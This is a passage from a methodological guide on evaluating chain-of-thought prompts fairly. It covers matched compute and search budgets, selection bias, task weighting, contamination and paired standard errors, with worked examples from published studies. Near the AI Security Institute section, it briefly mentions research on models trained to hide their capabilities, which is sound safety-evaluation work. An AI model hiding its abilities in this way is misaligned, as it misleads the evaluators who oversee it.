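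The evaluator should choose the main scale before seeing the results, because five measures and two orders of averaging make it easy to find a favourable combination afterwards. When the mean gain and the mean share of the gap closed favour different methods, the evaluator should report both and identify the tests that cause the disagreement. In the invented example, the evaluator would report that exemplars did better on the hard test and the instruction did better on the easy one, which is more useful to readers than either average.

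## Matching effort, data and compute

Two prompts with the same score can differ greatly in the effort, data and computation they require. "Let's think step by step" is a single sentence that fits any question, whereas exemplars take time to write, lengthen every prompt and give the evaluator more to adjust. When exemplars score higher, the worked solutions may have helped the model, or the gain may have come from the additional work, data or computation.

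| Resource | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing time | One sentence for all tasks | Several worked solutions for each task |
| Labelled examples | None for a standard phrase | One for each exemplar |
| Input tokens | The question and a phrase | The question and all the exemplars |
| Output tokens | Often more | Often fewer, since the model tends to copy short solutions |
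| Calls to the model | One, or two with a separate request for the answer | One |
| Trials to choose the prompt | None for a standard phrase, many in a search | None for fixed exemplars, many in a search |

An evaluator can trade some of these resources for others. Aali and colleagues built few-shot prompts with a method called BFRS, which uses labelled answers and computation instead of human-written solutions. The model attempts some training questions, and a program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. The program then tries random sets of these attempts as exemplars and keeps the set that scores best on separate questions. Their most expensive search cost less than $10.

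### The token count for one question

Sypherd, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Token Usage into Prompting Strategy Evaluation*, recorded token usage and accuracy for three open models. They estimated tokens by dividing character counts by four. The table shows their averages per GSM8K question for Qwen2.5 14B.

| Prompt | Input tokens | Output tokens | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
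| Bare question | 101 | 180 | 281 | 81.2% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 104 | 194 | 299 | 81.9% |
| Few-shot CoT, eight exemplars | 633 | 125 | 759 | 87.6% |

By this count, few-shot CoT uses 2.5 times as many tokens as zero-shot CoT. But a model can read its input in parallel and has to write its output one token at a time, so output tokens cost more. Suppose that an output token costs four times as much as an input token. In units of one input token, the two costs are

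$$\text{zero-shot: } 104 + 4 \times 194 = 880, \qquad \text{few-shot: } 633 + 4 \times 125 = 1{,}133.$$

Few-shot CoT is now only 29% more expensive, because the model copied the short solutions in its exemplars.

Caching can make it the cheaper method. The exemplars are the same for every question and come first in the prompt, so a server can process them once and reuse the result. They account for about 532 of the 633 input tokens. If a reused token costs a tenth of the normal price, the few-shot cost becomes

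$$101 + 0.1 \times 532 + 4 \times 125 \approx 654,$$

which is 26% less than the cost of zero-shot CoT.

Both prices are assumptions. Without caching, few-shot CoT is cheaper only when an output token costs at least 7.7 times as much as an input token. If cached input tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price, it is cheaper whenever that ratio is above about 0.7. The saving from caching disappears if a service caches only longer prompts, or if the evaluator picks different exemplars for each question.

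The original version of zero-shot CoT uses more tokens than this, because its second prompt repeats the question and all of the model's reasoning. With Qwen's token counts, the total is about 1,200 tokens without caching, slightly more than for few-shot CoT.

The accuracies in the table are less reliable than the token counts. Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars did not improve accuracy for most Qwen2.5 models after they fixed the scoring, and Sypherd and colleagues noticed some errors in answer extraction in their own tests. Part of the 5.7-point lead may come from exemplars making answers easier to extract.

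### Prompts chosen by their scores

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score will overstate how good that prompt is. Suppose ten phrases each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator tests each on 200 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 5 points too high on average. In practice the phrases are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller, though not zero. Comparing the highest score with the score from a single set of exemplars would unfairly favor the phrases. Choosing exemplars by their test scores would likewise favor the exemplars.

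In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argued that many few-shot results were inflated by extra labelled data. A prompt might contain only five examples, but researchers had often used many more to choose its wording. The paper calls this "tuned few-shot learning". In "true few-shot learning", the researcher makes every choice using only the few examples.

They tested how much difference this makes with nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3. The task was to complete facts, such as where Dante was born. For each of 41 kinds of fact, they had about 12 candidate prompts and five labelled examples. One way they chose among the prompts was cross-validation, in which the model is given four of the examples and predicts the fifth, until it has predicted each example once. They then picked the prompt that gave the correct answers the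 highest probability.

Prompts chosen with only five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts, closing 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, a prompt chosen by cross-validation had only about a 56% chance of beating the average prompt.

The 5 to 7 points come from older models recalling facts, so they may not apply to reasoning in current models, but the data used for tuning should still be counted. Perez and colleagues say that a tuned method should be compared with methods that train on the same total amount of data. The "take a deep breath" prompt is zero-shot, but finding it took a lot of data because the search scored candidate prompts on labelled training questions.

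### An equal search budget

The remedy is to give both methods the same chance to improve, on questions that play no part in the final score:

1. Set aside the test questions before trying any prompts.
2. Write the same number of candidates for each method, such as ten phrases and ten sets of exemplars.
3. Score all the candidates on the same development questions, with the same model settings.
4. Run the best candidate from each method once on the test questions.

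Ten sets of exemplars still take more work to write than ten phrases. To match labour instead, researchers could give each method an hour of a person's time, which might favour the phrases.

Official guidance recommends a similar separation of data. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is advice for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. It calls tuning a prompt on the final test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, and recording every setting tried and discarded.

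The guidance describes those percentages as only a rule of thumb, and they would be a poor choice for comparing two prompts on a small test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the final test would have only 40 to 59, and a score near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points. GSM8K avoids this problem because evaluators can tune on its thousands of separate training questions.

Aali and colleagues kept their data separate in this way, but they gave the methods unequal search budgets. BFRS had 16 trials to find good exemplars, and MIPROv2 had 13 to find a good combination of instructions and exemplars. Zero-shot CoT had no search, yet it averaged 66.2% over six models and seven tests, compared with 66.3% for the searched prompts. The extra trials should have favoured the exemplars, so they can't explain why exemplars did almost no better.

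The exemplars also made prompts much longer. Zero-shot CoT added 164 tokens to the standard prompt, BFRS added 1,741 and MIPROv2 added 1,816. The evaluators limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, so these results may not hold for problems that need long solutions.

In one of their results, on MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% with the prompt MIPROv2 chose, but 68.5% with plain zero-shot CoT. The search had only 35 validation questions for this test. With that few, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 8 points, so a bad prompt can easily win by luck.

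### One prompt, the best prompt and the average prompt

An evaluator who has tried several prompts can reasonably report any of three figures. The score of a prompt fixed in advance shows what to expect from that prompt. The average over several prompts estimates the score a user would get from a sensible prompt they hadn't tested. The best score helps show how much a model can do, but it tends to rise with the number of prompts tried.

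*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* contains enough results on MultiArith to calculate all three. Kojima and colleagues tried nine phrases that encourage reasoning and two sets of four exemplars, all on text-davinci-002.

| Figure reported | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot CoT | Lead of exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard phrase and first set of exemplars | 78.7% | 89.2% | 10.5 points |
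| Best of those tried | 78.7% | 90.5% | 11.8 points |
| Average of those tried | 67.0% | 89.9% | 22.9 points |

The exemplars' lead is about twice as large in the average scores as in the best scores. Scores varied far more across the nine phrases than across the two sets of exemplars, so writing a phrase without testing it is riskier than writing exemplars, at least with this model. The averages are rough because there were only two sets of exemplars, and another researcher might have chosen nine better or worse phrases. The comparison of best scores is also uneven because it uses the best of nine phrases but the best of only two sets of exemplars.

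### Equal numbers of chains

Self-consistency uses more computation with either method by sampling several chains of thought and taking the most frequent answer. It works because correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes often lead to different ones. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its chains and no wrong answer in more than 15%, a single chain will usually fail but a vote over many will almost always succeed. Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong.

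These are the GSM8K results for PaLM 540B.

| Method | One chain | Self-consistency | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CoT | 43.0% | 70.1% | 27.1 points |
| Few-shot CoT | 56.9% | 74.4% | 17.5 points |
| Lead of exemplars | 13.9 points | 4.3 points | |

Exemplars have a large advantage when each method uses one chain, but more than two thirds of it disappears when both methods use self-consistency. PaLM must have been able to answer many of the questions it got wrong with zero-shot CoT, but not reliably. An evaluator could also make zero-shot CoT appear 13.2 points better by giving it several chains and the exemplars only one.

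Kojima and colleagues' table comparing these scores doesn't give the number of chains. Sypherd and colleagues list 40 for the original work on self-consistency, the source of the 74.4%. If the zero-shot result used fewer, its disadvantage with an equal number of chains may be even smaller than 4.3 points.

Two methods that sample the same number of chains can use different numbers of tokens. A server can process the prompt once and generate all the chains from it, so the exemplars make up a smaller share of the total tokens as the number of chains grows. With the lengths measured for Qwen2.5 14B, zero-shot CoT uses more total tokens than few-shot CoT at eight or more chains, because its chains are longer.

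Extra chains do less for newer models. With few-shot CoT on GSM8K, ten chains raised Qwen2.5 14B from 87.6% to 89.7%. Qwen2.5 32B rose from 89.4% to 89.8% with five chains and gained nothing more with ten. Across three models and three benchmarks, Sypherd and colleagues report that going from one chain to ten took an average of about 6,700 extra tokens per percentage point gained. This average gives heavy weight to cases with tiny gains, and dividing all the extra tokens by all the extra points gives about 3,900. Both figures also count the exemplars again for every chain, so they overstate the compute used by a server that processes the prompt only once.

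### What a direct answer should be allowed to spend

The comparison between CoT and direct answers has the same problem, since a chain of thought uses far more computation than a direct answer. Sprague and colleagues reviewed 1,218 published comparisons from 110 papers and found that, outside mathematics, logic and other symbolic tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it. They don't count this difference as a success for CoT, because a fair comparison would match the computation, for example by combining direct answers to several different prompts.

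At the prices assumed earlier, one zero-shot chain on GSM8K costs about as much as seven direct answers of five tokens each. A vote over seven direct answers could plausibly make up a difference of 0.7 points on commonsense questions. It would be unlikely to close the gap in arithmetic, because the model would still have nowhere to write intermediate results.

It is also hard to make sure that a model asked for a direct answer doesn't write out its reasoning first. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of getting direct answers from 36 models. They either asked for the answer alone, or began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, which left no room to reason. The most accurate model, a commercial one with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher with CoT than with the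 requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with the forced ones. The requested answers therefore probably included a good deal of written reasoning.

In about one in five pairs of models, switching to forced answers changed which model gained more from CoT. It also reversed the measured effect of five-shot prompting in arithmetic. Forced answers make a stricter direct baseline, though few users would prompt a model that way.

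### Equal limits on output

Some recent studies match compute by limiting the number of tokens a model can output. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on all the GSM8K test questions with its thinking mode on and off, using the same limit for both. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. The two modes reached equal accuracy only at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

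This doesn't show that long reasoning is worse, because 98.6% of the responses with thinking on reached the 256-token limit, and the few that finished were all correct. The model also used different numbers of tokens under the same limit. With a limit of 2,048, it used an average of 744 tokens with thinking on and 153 with it off. Since 153 tokens is enough for a short worked solution, the test probably compared long chains of thought with short ones.

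*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a way to match the number of tokens models actually use. The researchers first ran each model without thinking and recorded the average number of tokens, then ran it with thinking and a limit slightly below that average. If the model reached the limit, they ended its thinking and added "Final Answer:" so that it could still respond. This makes the totals similar, but it interrupts a model that learned to reason at length, so a low score might only mean that the model is bad at stopping early. Plotting accuracy against tokens used, at several limits, would be more informative than a single matched score.

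Exemplars also change how long a model reasons. Ge and colleagues found that many correct responses with few-shot CoT clustered around 100 thinking tokens, which they attribute to the models imitating the exemplars. Lengths varied widely when the models were given only the question. The same token limit could therefore cut off many zero-shot responses and hardly any few-shot ones.

Neither study of output limits compares an instruction with exemplars, but the token counts for Qwen2.5 14B suggest a way to do so. Three zero-shot chains from one reading of the prompt use 686 tokens, slightly fewer than the 759 for one few-shot chain, so comparing a vote over the three with the single few-shot chain would be fair by that measure. If output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, however, the three chains cost 2,432 units and the few-shot chain 1,133. The evaluator has to decide whether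 to match tokens, money or time before running the test, because the choice could change which method wins.

### Different prompts for different models

Unequal prompting can also distort comparisons between models. Aali and colleagues give an example from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions. Qwen3 4B scored 65.4% with a plain prompt and 78.8% after MIPROv2 searched for a better one. The second score is slightly above DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on a public leaderboard. But R1's score was obtained without such a search, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model follows instructions better.

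In their MMLU-Pro results, Llama 3.3 70B scored 64.7% with the standard prompt and Qwen3 4B scored 44.9%. With zero-shot CoT, Llama scored 68.5% and Qwen 66.2%. If a developer compared Qwen's CoT score with Llama's standard score, the much smaller model would appear to be 1.5 points better, although it scores lower when both models get the same prompt.

Using the same prompt for every model prevents this, but the comparison can still be unfair if the prompt suits one model better. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends scoring all outputs the same way, but letting the prompts differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. In that case, each model should get the same search budget. For reasoning models, the Network also asks evaluators to report the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before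 it answers.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The UK's AI Security Institute has a checklist for elicitation experiments, based on its own practice. Researchers following it choose a suitable baseline and type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leaks between tuning and test data. They report results in a consistent format and include failures so that colleagues don't repeat them. They also fix any obvious faults in the set-up, check that the model has the right tools and try all the prompting techniques that might help, including chain of thought.

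The last instruction suits the Institute's purpose, which is to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities. A fixed budget is better for deciding whether exemplars beat a "think step by step" instruction, because a researcher who keeps trying until nothing helps may spend far more effort on one method than on the other.

The Institute also relates elicitation to the differing expertise and computing power of people who might misuse a model. Anyone can add "Let's think step by step", but writing good worked solutions to a virology problem requires knowledge of virology. In a safety test, a few-shot score with expert exemplars therefore estimates what a skilled person could get from the model, while a zero-shot score is closer to what a novice could get. Either score is only a lower bound on the model's abilities, since prompting can miss some that fine-tuning reveals. This happened on a coding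 task in *The Elicitation Game*, with models that researchers had trained to hide what they could do.

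## Pooling results over tasks, and the uncertainty of small differences

Claims such as "chain of thought improves reasoning" usually rest on an average over many tests. That average depends on which tests the evaluator included, and it can hide large effects in opposite directions. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) contains enough detail to show both problems. It reports results collected from other papers and from a large set of new tests.

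### What the literature reported

The 1,218 published comparisons mentioned earlier cover 264 datasets and came from three conferences in 2024. Of the 4,642 papers at these conferences, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answers. Sprague and colleagues left out methods that call the model several times, such as self-consistency, and systems that use outside tools.

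The average gain from CoT was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Symbolic tasks here are ones that a program could solve, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. Across the other 11 categories, the average gain was only 0.7 points. Some of the larger gains in these categories were also on tasks that involve calculation. The largest was on BIG-Bench Hard, where many tasks require counting or logic.

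These averages don't show whether the instruction or exemplars work better. When a paper tried several prompts, Sprague and colleagues took the best CoT score and the best direct score, whether or not the prompts contained exemplars. The 1,218 comparisons are also far from independent, since each paper supplied about 11 of them.

### Twenty datasets and 14 models

They ran their own tests with zero-shot prompts on 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and sorted the 20 datasets into five groups. "Soft reasoning" covers problems in ordinary language that take several inferences, such as murder mysteries. The last row of the table shows the results recalculated without GPQA.

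| Group | Direct answer | Zero-shot CoT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Mathematics without GPQA | 22.3% | 59.1% | +36.8 |

Sprague and colleagues count GPQA as mathematics, and all 14 models scored close to chance on it. Unreadable answers don't explain this, because the program could read every answer from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, yet neither scored above 25.9% with either prompt. Other studies report much higher GPQA scores, though for newer models. Qwen3 4B reached 50.0% in tests by Aali and colleagues, and a Qwen3 model scored 55.8% in *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026). An answer key whose letters no longer matched the order of the options would produce scores like these, but it is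 a guess that this happened.

A test on which every model guesses will show no gain from any prompt. GPQA is one of four tests in the mathematics group, so including it lowers the group's average gain by about nine points. Excluding it strengthens the conclusion that CoT helps most with mathematics.

### The equals sign

MMLU is in the knowledge group, but some of its 57 subjects are mathematical. To find out where its gain came from, Sprague and colleagues separated out the questions that had an equals sign in their text or in the model's response. They had first trained a classifier to predict when CoT would help, but it was no more accurate than this single feature.

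With GPT-4o, about 10% of MMLU questions had an equals sign, and they accounted for 2.4 of the 4.2 points gained. This works out to 23 points on those questions and two on the rest. On MMLU-Pro, which has more calculation, questions with an equals sign accounted for 17.1 of the 17.7 points gained.

The abstract's figure, that as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from such questions, describes the most favourable cases. Across the 14 models, the share ranges from 10% to 100%, with a median of about 62%. Llama 3.1 70B has a share of 94% but gained only 1.9 points in total, so a few questions could change its share considerably. The median on MMLU-Pro is 89%. Most of the gain from CoT therefore comes from questions with equations, but for several models a good part of the small gain on MMLU came from other questions.

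The equals sign is also a poor way to sort questions in advance, because it may appear only in the model's response. An evaluator has to run the model with CoT to find out which group a question belongs to.

### Planning and calculating

Sprague and colleagues then asked which part of a mathematical solution benefits from being written out. They had models turn each problem into a short program, which served as a plan. In one condition the model gave the answer straight after the plan, in another it worked through the plan step by step, and in a third a computer ran the program. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K-Hard uses the GSM8K problems but with larger numbers.

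| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20.1% | 4.4% |
| Plan, then direct answer | 19.6% | 5.5% |
| Plan, then written steps | 78.7% | 32.4% |
| Plan, then a computer | 80.3% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary few-shot CoT | 86.4% | 32.4% |

A plan barely helped if the model could not write out the calculation. This fits the earlier explanation that writing down intermediate results lets the model use them in later steps.

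Sprague and colleagues also conclude that CoT is a poor substitute for a proper solver. This is clearly true on GSM8K-Hard, where the large numbers pose no difficulty for the computer. But across five datasets and four models, the solver beat ordinary CoT in only 12 of 20 cases. It did worse than CoT with all four models on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, partly because the models often wrote plans that the solver could not run.

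### Exemplars help on some tests and not on others

Sprague and colleagues also ran ten of the models on most of the tests with exemplars. They report that few-shot prompts hardly changed which tasks benefit from CoT, and that few-shot and zero-shot CoT perform similarly. The second claim holds for mathematics but not for some other tests. The averages below are calculated from their published scores. ContextHub consists of formal logic problems put into ordinary language, and Team Allocations asks the model to assign people to jobs.

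| Test | Exemplars | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot CoT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 80.7% | 81.3% | +0.6 |
| MATH | 4 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 5 | 71.9% | 73.3% | +1.4 |
| Team Allocations (nine models) | 1 | 50.3% | 62.4% | +12.1 |
| ContextHub, deductive, level 2 | 3 | 48.5% | 66.5% | +18.0 |

The small difference on GSM8K comes from one model. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 85.6% zero-shot to 96.1% few-shot, while the other nine models lost half a point on average. But 10.5% of Llama's zero-shot answers were unreadable, compared with 0.1% of its few-shot answers, which is enough to account for the whole rise. So these results agree with Cheng and colleagues' finding that exemplars no longer help most recent models with mathematics.

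On ContextHub, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score doubled, from 45.0% to 90.2%. Exemplars with bare answers raised the average direct score by only 3.5 points, so the worked solutions must have contributed most of the improvement. With the instruction alone, models as different as Mistral 7B and GPT-4o scored around 50%, which suggests that the prompt left something about the task unclear. The answers are "true", "false" or "neither", and perhaps the exemplars showed when "neither" is right.

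On Team Allocations, CoT without an exemplar lowered the scores of 10 of 14 models, while CoT with an exemplar raised the scores of 6 of 9. Sprague and colleagues think the last step of the problem is hard to describe in an instruction but easier to see in an example. Both cases fit the earlier finding that exemplars help when they contain a procedure the model would not otherwise follow.

### The average depends on the mix of tests

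Because the effects differ so much, an evaluator can get almost any average by choosing the tests. The next table mixes two kinds of task in different proportions. The middle column combines the average gains on mathematics (27.6 points) and commonsense (0.9 points). The last column combines two results for Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because they have opposite signs. Exemplars lowered its MATH score by 6.0 points and raised its ContextHub score by 23.3 points.

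| Share of mathematics | Average gain from CoT | Lead of exemplars over the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | +20.4 |
| 25% | 7.6 | +16.0 |
| 50% | 14.3 | +8.7 |
| 75% | 20.9 | +1.3 |
| 90% | 24.9 | −3.1 |

The score on each test is the same in every row, and only the share of mathematics changes. CoT looks seven times as useful on a suite that is 90% mathematics as on one that is 10% mathematics, and the ranking of the two CoT methods reverses for this model. A suite's average is therefore informative only for someone whose own questions have a similar mix.

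Longjohn and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among image models. A model that ranked sixth overall came first when they gave most of the weight to tasks about the structure of a scene, such as judging distance. They suggest plotting the winner for every possible set of weights, with grey marking the areas where the lead is too small to trust.

The type of average matters as well, even when every task has equal weight. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, wanted to reward models that do reasonably well on everything, so they used the harmonic mean. If the accuracies on $T$ tasks are $a_1, \dots, a_T$ in percent, their score is

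$$\frac{T}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1}{a_t + 1}},$$

where the added 1 avoids division by zero. DeepSeek-R1 beat every general-purpose model on the ordinary average over questions. On the harmonic mean it scored 6.8, behind two of them.

The harmonic mean is very sensitive to the worst tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on two of the 23 tasks, which together make up 59% of the sum in the denominator. Two more correct answers out of 200 on each would have raised its score from 6.8 to 9.7, almost level with the best general-purpose model. Kazemi and colleagues also report that scores below chance mostly came from models that kept generating text without giving a final answer. A few formatting or length failures can therefore produce a large difference in "general reasoning" scores.

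### Tests that are too easy

Kazemi and colleagues built their benchmark because the best models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. They replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. In early 2025, the best model they tested answered 54.2% of the questions correctly.

Prompts can't differ much in score on a test the model has nearly solved, so including such a test in an average pulls the average difference towards zero. Suppose exemplars lead by six points on two hard tests and make no difference on six that are nearly solved. The average lead is 1.5 points, which looks like a small general effect, although the effect is moderate on the only tests that could show one. Nearly solved tests also have little random variation, which can make the misleading average look precise. Rescaling the scores before averaging causes other problems near the ceiling, as described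 earlier.

### Questions the model has seen before

Popular tests are on the internet and can end up in a model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked for this by giving models only the beginning of each problem. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-question version of MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of more than half. Given the first 80%, it answered 63.8% of the problems correctly.

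*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found signs of MATH and GSM8K in the training data of four small models. Their contamination scores on MATH ranged from 26.3% for Gemma 2 2B to 70.8% for a Falcon model, compared with about 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, a comparison model. These signs disappeared when the researchers kept a benchmark's format and difficulty but redefined its arithmetic operators.

Such tests produce false positives and false negatives, which are the subject of *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026). A false positive could arise because a model can often guess the last few words of a question it has never seen.

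The effect of contamination on a comparison of prompts is hard to predict. Sprague and colleagues expect it to help direct answers most, because a model that has memorized an answer doesn't need to work it out. This would make the gain from CoT look too small. But a model may also have memorized worked solutions, which would help it when it writes out steps. In a comparison of exemplars with an instruction, a model that has memorized the solution should do well with either, so the difference would shrink.

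That is a possible objection to Cheng and colleagues' results, which rely heavily on Qwen2.5 and MATH. Scores on GSM8K-Hard weaken the objection, because a model can't have learned those answers from the original test. Sprague and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K-Hard with both prompts, and exemplars changed the scores by −2.0 to +1.2 points. Memory of specific answers is therefore unlikely to be the main reason exemplars stopped helping with school mathematics.

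### Tasks on which written reasoning does harm

An average gain near zero can combine improvements and losses. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), a chain-of-thought prompt lowered the accuracy of MedGemma, a medical model, by 5.7 points. Over 4,183 questions, it made 750 correct answers wrong and corrected 512 wrong ones. In one case the model identified organophosphate poisoning and named the right antidote, atropine, but then continued reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the patient worse.

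The paper attributes the errors mainly to long answers, noting that 90.7% exceeded 500 characters. This is weak evidence unless the model's correct answers were shorter, since almost any chain of thought is longer than that.

Reasoning models have a similar problem. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes accuracy as rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning is associated with failure on questions about what other people believe. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, so length itself seems to cause some of the failures, though hard questions may also take longer.

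*Thinking Past the Answer* tracked the answer a model would give at each point in its reasoning. Models often reached the right answer and then changed it. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the Qwen3 model's score on GPQA from 55.8% to 77.9%. The higher figure is probably an upper bound, because choosing the best moment requires knowing the answer, and a model that switches among four options will sometimes land on the right one by luck.

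Some of the apparent harm from CoT is only a scoring problem. In the tests by Sprague and colleagues, CoT lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's average commonsense score by 3.5 points. But the scoring program could not read about 2.9% of the model's CoT answers, compared with almost none of its direct answers. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.4 points on CommonsenseQA, where the program could not read 8.6% of its CoT answers. These unreadable answers could account for most or all of both losses.

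### One question out of 1,319

Many recent comparisons depend on differences of a point or less, so it matters how large a difference must be to be meaningful. Cheng and colleagues' error counts for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, given earlier, are a good example to work through.

| | Right with eight exemplars | Wrong with eight exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without exemplars** | 1,045 | 91 |
| **Wrong without exemplars** | 92 | 91 |

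The model got 1,136 of the 1,319 questions right without exemplars and 1,137 with them. The scores are 86.1% and 86.2%.

The usual way to judge such a difference is to compare it with its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary if the evaluator drew a new set of similar questions. If two separate groups of questions had produced the scores, the standard error would be

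$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} \approx 1.34 \text{ points},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and $n$ is the number of questions.

Both prompts had the same questions, however, and some questions are hard whatever the prompt. This shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the questions on which the prompts disagree matter. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of questions that only one of the prompts got right, the paired standard error is

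$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{183}}{1319} \approx 1.03 \text{ points}.$$

The observed difference is 0.08 points, far below one standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to +2.1 points, so exemplars could plausibly help or harm this model by up to two points. A difference of 0.2 points, the size of the best results for exemplars in some of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, would also be too small to distinguish from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 139,000 questions with the same rate of disagreement.

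The counts come from a chart that compares three prompts, and the figure of 183 disagreements between two of them assumes that "unique" errors are defined without regard to the third. This reading looks right because it gives accuracies very close to the 85.4% and 86.4% that Sprague and colleagues found for the same model. If "unique" errors also had to be absent under the third prompt, the two prompts would disagree on more than 183 questions.

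The MedGemma result is much clearer. 750 answers went from right to wrong and 512 from wrong to right, which gives a paired standard error of about 0.84 points, so the loss of 5.7 points is nearly seven standard errors. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a difference of more than five standard errors is beyond doubt.

Pairing requires no extra model runs, only a record of which questions the model got right with each prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends pairing wherever feasible and gives an example in which it cuts the variance by a third. Publishing the four counts in the table above, rather than only the two accuracies, would let readers do the calculation themselves.

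The counts also show that two prompts with equal averages can differ on individual questions. At least one of the two prompts led to the right answer on 1,228 questions (93.1%). If someone ran both prompts and accepted only matching answers, at least 92% of the accepted answers would be right.

### Greedy decoding and the remaining uncertainty

Cheng and colleagues give no measure of spread because they used greedy decoding, which removes the randomness that the Wharton researchers measured with repeated trials. It doesn't affect the uncertainty calculated above, which comes from the choice of questions. The two scores would stay the same if the same 1,319 questions were run again, but would probably change with a different set of 1,319.

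The choice of prompt adds more uncertainty. Someone who claims that exemplars don't help usually means exemplars in general, not one particular set of eight. Suppose that the true accuracies of different sets vary with a standard deviation of one point. The standard error of the comparison is then

$$\sqrt{1.03^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

Doubling the number of questions would reduce it only to about 1.2, while testing five sets of exemplars would reduce it to about 1.1. When a claim is about instructions in general, their wording adds variation in the same way.

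Related questions are another source of error. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. The evaluator should then treat the passage, not the question, as the unit of analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a reported standard error were one point, the true one would then be between 1.7 and 2.5 points.

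### Uncertainty in an average over tasks

Averaging over tasks can make a result less certain than the total number of questions suggests. If task $j$ has weight $w_j$ and its score has variance $V_j$, and the tasks are independent, the average has variance

$$\sum_j w_j^2 V_j.$$

Longjohn and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Two models tie on the two larger tasks, but on the smallest task one model gets 115 right and the other 100. The difference in average accuracy is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.0 to +5.9. The interval is this wide despite the more than 30,000 questions because the smallest task's 200 questions determine a third of the average.

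They then narrow the interval to between 0.3 and 2.1 points with a Bayesian model, which combines the data with prior expectations. They give these priors as much weight as 4,000 answers per task and set them to favor the second model by 2.5 points. The method can be useful when good prior knowledge exists, but in this example the conclusion comes largely from the priors.

Adding more models also helps less than it seems to. If 14 models answer the same questions, an unlucky selection of questions can affect all of them. Cheng and colleagues' tests of seven ways to choose exemplars have the shared-baseline problem described earlier, because all seven comparisons for a model use the same zero-shot run.

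### Many comparisons

The more comparisons a study makes, the more differences will look convincing by chance. Sprague and colleagues tested whether the gains on commonsense, knowledge and soft reasoning were statistically significant, making 182 comparisons across 13 datasets and 14 models. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about nine would appear significant even if CoT had no effect.

They used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

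$$\frac{0.05}{182} \approx 0.00027.$$

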